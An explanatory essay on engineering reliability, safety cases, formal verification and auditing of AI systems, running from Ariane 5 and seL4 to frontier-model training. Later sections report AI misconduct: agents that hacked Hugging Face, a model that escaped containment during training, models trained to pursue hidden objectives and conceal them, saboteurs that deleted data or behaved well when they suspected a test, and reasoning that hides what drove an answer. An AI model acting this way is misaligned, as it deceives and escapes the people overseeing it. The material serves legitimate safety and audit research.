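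Operating hours are a poor measure of experience for software, because a program fails when it receives an input that exposes a fault, whereas a worn bearing may fail at any time. Ladkin illustrates this with an invented temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. A customer installs it in a plant with a few hours of extreme heat every day. In earlier plants, extreme heat led to a shutdown, and the software restarted afterwards. In the new plant the software keeps running, and new chips in the sensor send it four error reports at once. The third time this happens, the error log overflows and the software stops. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows roughly one failure in ten years.

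Ladkin concludes that a good record counts only if the software will receive the same mix of inputs as before and the user has detected every failure. A new version also needs a new record. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) restricts software claims based on such records to safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2, and warns that hidden internal states can make a program behave differently under the same recorded conditions.

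A language model could satisfy these conditions in a narrow job. Suppose the benefit office handling Maria's claim keeps one version of its model, and caseworkers reread 1,000 typical emails without finding a mistake. By the same formula, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, the caseworkers would have to reread about three million emails without finding a mistake. If the supplier then updates the model, they have to start again.

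The conditions are much harder to meet for a public chatbot. Its users keep finding new things to ask, and some search for inputs that make it fail. Many failures also go unnoticed because someone who gets a convincing wrong answer has no reason to report it.

### The safety case

Such evidence goes into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think developing or deploying a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

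According to Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, the designer normally begins by drawing a boundary around everything that counts as part of the system, then specifies the conditions in which people will use it. A boundary that is too small leaves some risks that nobody deals with, while one that is too large makes the designer answer for things that nobody on the project controls.

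For the benefit office, the top claim might be that at most 1% of awards are wrong when claimants write in English about their own households. That claim rests on smaller ones:

- The rules engine applies the regulations correctly. The evidence is a proof or a complete set of tests.
- The model misreads fewer than 1% of emails. The evidence is a sample that caseworkers have reread.
- Future emails will resemble the sample. This is an assumption, so someone has to keep checking it.

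With the 3% error rate from the earlier example, the second claim fails, and the office can see which step it has to improve. Laying out the argument also reveals research problems, which appear as claims that nobody knows how to get evidence for.

### Four questions to ask of a design

Together, these practices suggest four questions. Neither NASA nor the IEC publishes them as a list, which is a synthesis made for this comparison.

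1. Can people state the required property and measure it?
2. Does anyone know how often the parts fail under the conditions of use?
3. Is there a rule for working out the whole system's behaviour from the properties of its parts?
4. Can people estimate the cost and time from earlier projects?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the problem is one of engineering, though solving it may still be expensive. If any answer is no, research is needed on that point.

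| | Seizure score | Benefit claims | Frontier model that never deceives its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Predicted risks match how many patients have seizures | Correct awards, where caseworkers agree on what is correct | No agreed measure outside planted examples |
| Failure rates | Known from new patients | Known for one version, after checking a sample | Unknown |
| Rule for the whole | Add the points and apply the formula | Combine the error rates of the steps | None known |
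| Cost and time | Similar scores exist | Similar software exists | No completed project |

The questions also help in judging promises. The forum essay *AI Transparency* proposes a model that must pass all its thoughts through small English-language "thought registers". Someone could read each thought and press a stop button if it looked dangerous. The essay estimates that a good team could build a reasonably capable version within a year.

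A team may well be able to build the registers, and could easily state and measure their size. But transparency requires the English to mean the same thing to the model and the reader, and the essay offers no way to measure that. It acknowledges that a model could use double meanings, but calls this unlikely because training would give it no incentive. It cites no earlier project to support the figure of a year. Building the registers could therefore be an engineering problem, but showing that the result is transparent remains a research problem.

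### Twenty steps at 99%

Even if every part has a known failure rate, the whole can be much less reliable. Suppose a system takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that every step is right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So the system makes at least one mistake on 18% of its cases. To get 99% of cases right, each step would have to be right 99.95% of the time, and engineers would have to test every step far more thoroughly to confirm that.

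Independence is a strong assumption. If each step is right 99% of the time, the whole system could be right on anywhere from 80% to 99% of cases, depending on how much the errors overlap. Accuracy is highest when the same difficult cases cause the errors at every step, and lowest when no case causes more than one error.

For a chain of steps, overlapping errors are good news. With backups they are bad news. If two units each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Safety engineers allow for common causes by assuming that some share β of failures affects both units. The chance of losing both is then about

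βp + ((1 − β)p)²,

where p is the failure rate of one unit. With p at 1% and β at only 10%, both units fail about once in 900 times. If they run identical software and receive identical inputs, β can be close to 100%, and the backup hardly helps.

Checks can greatly improve the result. If a check catches nine in ten errors at each of the 20 steps, and someone corrects those errors, each step is wrong only 0.1% of the time and the whole system is right in about 98% of cases. But the check has to catch errors that the step itself misses. Asking a second copy of a language model to review how the first read "stays most weekends" may not help much, because both could make the same mistake.

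Maria's claim has only one opaque step, so if the rules are correct, the award is right about as often as the model's reading. An AI agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps that depend on a model. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, 200 independent steps without checks would all be right about 13% of the time.

### The software that had worked on Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official inquiry report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software was part of a unit that measures the rocket's position and movement and sends the results to the main computer.

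One function in the unit aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed became too large for the program to convert into the format it used, which caused an error.

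The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, because both ran the same software and received the same inputs. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

The supplier had followed the specification, which treated any fault as a random hardware failure that the backup could handle. The engineers had looked for this type of error and identified seven variables at risk, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. Their reasoning about one of the other three was wrong, and the project's partners had agreed not to put Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's requirements. Nobody tested the unit with that trajectory before the flight. Simulations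 afterwards reproduced the failure.

The Ariane 5 failure was an engineering failure, since a known test would have found the fault and engineers knew how to fix it. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct. The lesson for AI is that a component's good record can be relied on in new conditions only after someone has checked how they differ from the old ones. For Ariane 5, the important difference was a speed that engineers could calculate, but a company that moves a language model from answering questions to operating a bank's computers may not know which differences matter.

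### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof can remove much of this uncertainty about how parts combine. It derives a property of the whole system from stated assumptions, in steps so small that a program can check each one. Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but checking it is routine, and a proof checker can be small enough for people to inspect carefully.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues showed in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that this can work for real software. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do with the computer. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a language close to the machine's own instructions. The team proved that the C code matches its specification for every possible input. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, compared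 with a little over two to design and write the kernel.

About nine of those 20 years went into methods and tools the team could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The team expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six. The project showed that a whole kernel could be verified this way, which had been uncertain, and it let people estimate the effort the next one would take.

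The method is still practical only for fairly small programs. Segerie and Gédéon imagined replacing a general AI system with 100 million lines of plain code. At six person-years per kernel, proofs for that much code would take about 70,000 person-years if the effort grew in proportion to the number of lines. Interactions between parts would probably raise the figure.

Proofs also depend on their assumptions. Klein's team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, although later work removed some of these assumptions. An engineer could have correctly proved that the Ariane software never overflows at Ariane 4's speeds, but Ariane 5 would still have broken up because it flew faster.

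People can prove things about neural networks too. *AI Transparency* claims that the only way to prove one safe is to try every possible input, but a small example shows otherwise. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the network

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ + h₂.

Since h₁ can't exceed 2 and h₂ can't exceed 1, the output can't exceed 3. This bound holds for infinitely many inputs, and finding it doesn't require testing any of them. But the true maximum is 2, because h₁ is largest when x₂ is 0 and h₂ is largest when x₂ is 1. Over many layers, such overestimates accumulate and can make the bound useless. More exact methods avoid them but need much more computation. Guy Katz and colleagues used one in *Reluplex* (2017) to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each.

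Scale is only part of the difficulty with language models. People also have to be able to state the property mathematically, such as "the output never exceeds 3".

### Trying to prove that an AI causes no harm

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro think mathematical proof is the way to control AI more capable than people. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose that people specify what a system must never do, and that AI write both the system and a proof that it complies. Hardware could block any program without a valid proof. Automated tools would turn anything useful that a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

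Proof checking is attractive because nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows, so it rejects a false proof submitted by a deceptive model. Segerie and Gédéon's plan would instead rely on AI models to judge whether code is safe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the specification.

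An insulin pump makes a good example, with invented numbers and no meals or exercise. Let the patient's blood sugar be g. The specification is that it must not fall below 70. The world model says that each unit of insulin lowers it by between 20 and 50. If the pump never gives more than (g − 70)/50 units, the lowest possible result is

g − 50 × (g − 70)/50 = 70,

so the pump meets the specification, whatever network chooses the dose within that limit. Now suppose that one patient is unusually sensitive, and each unit lowers her blood sugar by 60. At a blood sugar of 200, the pump may give 2.6 units, which would take her down to 44. The proof is valid and she is in danger, because the world model was wrong about her.

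A general AI assistant writes to people, runs programs and gives advice, so it would need a much larger world model, one that includes how readers respond and what they do next. "Causes no harm" also has no equivalent of the number 70. People disagree about which effects are harmful, and many harms appear only later. No method yet turns "causes no harm" into a specification that a verifier could use.

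Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. He said the AI threats that worry people most involve biology and society, which are too complex to model well enough and whose starting conditions nobody can measure in sufficient detail. He also doubted that AI would make the work much easier in time. Even a formally verified device, he argued, needs repeated physical inspection because someone could tamper with it.

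Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered such criticisms in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters of the approach don't claim certainty about the world or need a complete model of it. A model can include its own uncertainty, and a cautious one can overstate the danger. In the pump example, engineers could widen the range from 50 to 80, which would keep the sensitive patient safe but give most patients smaller doses than they could tolerate. This works well for pumps and power grids, where experts know roughly what to be cautious about. It helps little with a general assistant, because a model cautious enough to cover everything the assistant's readers might do would probably forbid nearly every useful answer.

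Later results have weakened Dickson's doubt about help from AI. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, again including Tegmark, asked language models to write programs with proofs for more than 12,000 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, Dafny, but only 27% in another, Lean. On a simpler set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. This is rapid progress on writing code and proofs for existing specifications, but it has done little to resolve the problems Dickson raised about the world model and the specification of harm.

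### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

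Developers can already write the parts of such a case that concern containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and that the company has its strongest models try to break out. A claim such as "this cluster has no route to the internet" is about computers and cables, so engineers can state and test it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that another OpenAI system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, a delay that anyone with access can time.

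The guidelines also cover record-keeping and management. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes logs that nobody can alter and alerts that pause a run automatically. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a colleague outside the training team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. These practices are ordinary in other dangerous industries, and a company can show that it follows them. The added computation is also becoming predictable, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers.

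Monitoring is harder to justify than containment. OpenAI wants monitors that catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. A developer can plant 200 examples and, if the monitor finds 190, report a 95% detection rate in the safety case. That rate doesn't apply to kinds of misbehaviour nobody thought to plant. The monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which is useful only if the model writes down what it is doing. The guidelines keep automated graders from seeing that reasoning because a model rewarded for harmless-looking thoughts might learn to hide harmful ones. *AI Transparency* had proposed using training to keep a model's thoughts readable, which could create this problem.

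Nobody can yet write the part of the case showing that the model won't try to cause harm. OpenAI concedes in the November post that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on the other layers during training. Suppose containment, monitoring and the model's own training each fail one time in ten. All three would fail together one time in a thousand if the failures were independent. But they may be linked, as they were when identical inputs disabled both of Ariane's units. A model skilled enough to escape its container may also be skilled at avoiding the monitor, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten. Containment had already failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

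Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve, and companies would continue much as before, but with the reviewers' approval. Long similarly argues that safety engineering's methods run into unsolved scientific problems as soon as anyone applies them to advanced AI.

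Their objection is strongest against a case for releasing such a model, which requires loosening containment. A case for one training run can claim only that the model stays inside a tested enclosure and that staff can stop it quickly. This is useful even if nobody understands the model, but developers have to renew the case for each more capable model, because the new one may find an exit that the old one missed. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that progress in AI has already outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

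OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limit mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.72 gives a perplexity of about 15, and lower values mean better predictions. Perplexity is easy to state and calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

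## What an audit can establish

An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal code could quickly check its perplexity figures, but it is less clear what else she would learn. People who call for transparent AI usually assume that anyone who can see inside a system can find out what is wrong with it. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because "audit" can mean at least four different things:

| Audit of | What the auditor examines | A claim she can check | What she can miss |
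|---|---|---|---|
| Records and procedures | Logs, version histories, sign-offs | A manager approved this version of the model before the bank used it | Whether the model is any good |
| Reasons | One case and the factors behind it | The bank refused Jane Doe mainly because of her debts | Whether the bank treats people like Jane fairly |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs she chooses | The model treats men and women with the same records alike | Inputs that nobody tried |
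| Internals | Rules, curves or weights | No rule uses ethnicity | Parts that nobody can interpret |

A lender could pass an audit of its records with a model that refuses everyone born in May.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it must include every principal reason. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she moved too recently.

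The interpretation describes two ways to choose the reasons, and allows others that give similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose that Jane's bank uses a scorecard with three factors:

| Factor | Jane's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
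|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 32 | 30 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 33 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 14 | 18 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, Jane lost the most points on her payment history (12) and slightly fewer on her debts (10). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her debts (18). The bank may use either comparison, and an auditor can recompute both from the scorecard. If the bank used boosted trees instead, no factor would have its own points, because each factor's effect depends on the others. The bank would need a post-hoc explanation to divide up the score, and the auditor would have to judge whether the explanation accurately described how the trees produced the score.

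The bureau used to give lenders more explicit guidance about this. In a 2022 circular, it told them not to use algorithms so complex that they couldn't give accurate reasons. In another in 2023, which Capps endorsed in his statement to the Senate forum, it warned them not to just pick the nearest reason from a sample form. The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases, according to NCLC (2025), a US centre for consumer law. Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, whatever kind of model a lender uses, but it doesn't require an audit of the model's behaviour or internals.

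From December 2027, the duties in the European Union's AI Act will apply to many high-risk systems, including those that score people's credit or decide who gets public benefits. Providers will have to keep technical documentation and automatic logs, which an auditor can check. They will also have to show that their systems are accurate and robust, which requires testing how the systems behave. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

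The Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, but it doesn't require anyone to understand a network's weights. Authorities can demand source code only when other checks have proved insufficient. Most providers of these systems will assess their own compliance, so the Act often requires the materials for an audit without requiring an outsider to carry one out.

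It also exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, and its example is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what the language model does with Maria's email. Her benefit office could argue that its model is exempt, but the exemption isn't meant for systems that materially influence a decision. The model's entry for "partner at home" determined whether Maria received $206.20 a week or nothing, so a regulator should probably reject the argument.

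Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Auditors can establish whether a company followed its own safety rules, but they have no accepted way to check a frontier model's weights for harmful tendencies, so the audits will probably focus on records and procedures. If they do, a company with weak rules could pass every year by following them.

### Faults that people found by looking inside

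The best-known example of why it helps to be able to read a model comes from pneumonia care. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model, a set of readable rules, rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that relied on it would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

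The researchers also had a more accurate neural network. They decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Caruana's team later fitted a generalised additive model to pneumonia data, and the asthma pattern appeared again. Doctors can see the asthma term in such a model and correct it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less safe, because another column, such as medication, might carry the same pattern.

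Ordinary testing would not have caught the fault. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients died with intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. A model that gave asthma patients a 5% risk would look accurate on new records from the same hospitals, even if 20% of them would die if sent home. Someone who already suspected the problem could have tested the neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes and watching the predicted risk fall, but people came to suspect it by reading the rules.

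The New York manhole models are a similar case. Engineers could spot the models' mistakes once interpretable models had replaced the black boxes. But the account in INFORMS comes from Rudin, the leading advocate of interpretable models, and doesn't include the number of mistakes the engineers found.

Disclosure mattered more than simplicity for the DNA software in New York. ProPublica reported in 2017 that a defense expert who read the source code found that the program left some data out of its calculations, and that users would not necessarily know. Rudin quotes a later ruling in which the judge noted estimates that the chance of an incorrect conclusion was over 50% for samples from four or more people. People wrote this program by hand, so its source code contained its method. The code for running a language model reveals far less, because what the model has learned is in its weights.

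These cases show that openness can expose serious faults, but not how often it does, because nobody counts the faults that people miss when they read a model. The people who found these faults also had expert knowledge and a reason to look for problems.

### People who could see the formula and still missed the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when ordinary people use a transparent model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The simplest version of the formula used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

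The researchers then showed everyone an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they would plausibly be worth in such a small home. People who saw the formula had the information to spot this, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who had only the black box.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the formula make the mistake harder to correct? |
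|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, but no clear difference with it |

People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people given an eight-input black box, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

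Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed more accurately, which may have fixed an inflated number in their minds. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the effect remained, so distraction seems to be at least part of the explanation.

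The experiments tested one kind of model on one task, with members of the public who earned at most $2.50 each. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day might do better. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and seeing where it would fail. A model can be easy for an analyst to audit even if showing users its formula makes them less alert. A court could have an analyst examine the model before anyone uses it. Judges could then record their own view of each case before seeing the score, and receive a warning when a case is unusual.

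Later research supports some of this caution. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. These were post-hoc explanations, so the result doesn't show how clinicians would do with an interpretable model.

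Other explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made an answer much easier to check. Six whole numbers on a seizure scorecard might make checking that much easier, but the 253 charts of a large additive model almost certainly wouldn't.

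### Four teams and a hidden objective

Nobody can read a language model's weights the way Caruana read a curve, so researchers test audits by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

The researchers first trained a Claude model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid disclosing that it did so. The model also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores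 from reward models, even when users would not want the result.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and examining its internal features with a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed.

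People often cite this result as evidence that auditors need to see inside a model. It is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted one. The experiment also didn't separate access to the weights from access to the training data. The data contained documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, so a team that found those documents had nearly found the answer. There would be no such documents in the training data for a fault that arose by accident.

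An AI agent can repeat the game because it can start afresh each time, while people can't once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the objective in 13% of its attempts. It often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to its successes. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, which may have inflated these results.

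### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Comparing auditing tools requires more than one hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

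| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a setting that pushes the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
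| Chat, and a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools didn't use the model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with tougher training against confessing, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents that could only chat with the model.

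AuditBench and Marks's experiment tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The AuditBench agent couldn't search the training data, and it was a small model that often misused its tools. For example, one hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The internal features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. The pneumonia rules posed a similar problem, because seeing that one of them was dangerous took medical knowledge.

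Access to internals did help in individual cases. One group of models was sceptical about regulation only when it concerned AI. An agent that could only chat found this in 1 of 16 attempts, and one that could also see internal features found it in 8. But agents using two of the helpers found it in 15, so an auditor could have done better without access to the weights. In another game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, seeing only the models' answers wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Whether auditors need a model's internals therefore depends on the fault and the other tools available.

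### Planted faults and natural ones

All these success rates come from tests on models that researchers deliberately gave faults. Such models are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, the rates overstate how often audits would find natural faults.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. For each quirk, they trained several versions by different methods and adjusted them so that all showed the quirk about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with four tools, including the Jacobian lens. The tools' success depended strongly on the training method used to plant the quirk.

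The usual way to plant a fault is to train a finished model further on examples of it. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed their examples into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, and this often made the fault harder to find. It was generally much harder still to find when they trained a new model on the outputs of one that already had the fault. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, so the faults that are easier to find may be less realistic.

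A second distortion can make audits look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training a fault into a model often damages it in other ways. In one published set, researchers had trained models to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car. When an auditor asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The models that recovered most of their general ability also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, an older method related to the Jacobian lens.

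The two distortions work in opposite directions, so no single correction can turn a success rate on planted faults into one for natural faults. Wang and colleagues tried to make planted faults more realistic by training models with biases that a medical model might pick up from ordinary data, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. But each of these is still a single fault that someone planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely.

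### Audits of models before release

Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it runs on its models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated tool generated about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly.

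The automated tool's report clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had also recorded blatant sabotage by the other two, but this was hard to spot among thousands of conversations. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations contain open sabotage and score 10 for bad behaviour, while the rest average 2. The overall average is then only 2.08. The auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations, so regulators should ask for the worst cases as well as the averages.

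The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, a deliberate choice that made the test easier. A more capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The Jacobian lens results made this possibility more concrete. Automated auditors have to invent whole situations, and inconsistencies in them can give the test away. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) proposes starting from a record of a real coding session instead. The auditor takes over partway through and continues for several turns, so the history the model sees is real up to that point.

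Auditors also need to estimate how many natural faults they have missed, and they can do this with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately. One finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if some problems are hard for both teams to find, which is likely for anything a model conceals. A regulator would still learn more from it than from a list of 25 problems with no indication of how complete the list was.

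### What a model writes before it answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives auditors a partial view of the process in plain English. Reading this reasoning requires no new science and can reveal a lot. One of Anthropic's saboteur models, asked to release another model without authorisation, referred in its private reasoning to its "actual hidden goal" of sabotage. It then refused, partly because the request might be a test, so an auditor who saw only the answer would have recorded good behaviour.

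Reading a model's written reasoning also helps catch cheating during training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor caught 95% of certain cheats on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

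A rate of 25% is far too low to trust the stated reasons for one decision. If Maria's benefit office showed her the model's reasoning, that reasoning could easily omit the factor that decided her case. The same rate could be useful for finding an influence that affects many decisions. If each of 20 affected answers had an independent 25% chance of revealing the real influence, at least one would do so more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.75²⁰). In practice the answers wouldn't be independent, because a model may mention some influences often and others never. An auditor can therefore learn a lot from a passage that reveals an improper influence, but she shouldn't conclude that a model has none because she found no such passage.

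Written reasoning may also become less reliable as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to what the model was doing than that of earlier models. Auditors who rely on written reasoning will have to repeat tests like Chen's on each new model, using influences relevant to the decision, such as an applicant's ethnicity or a sentence about who stays at weekends.
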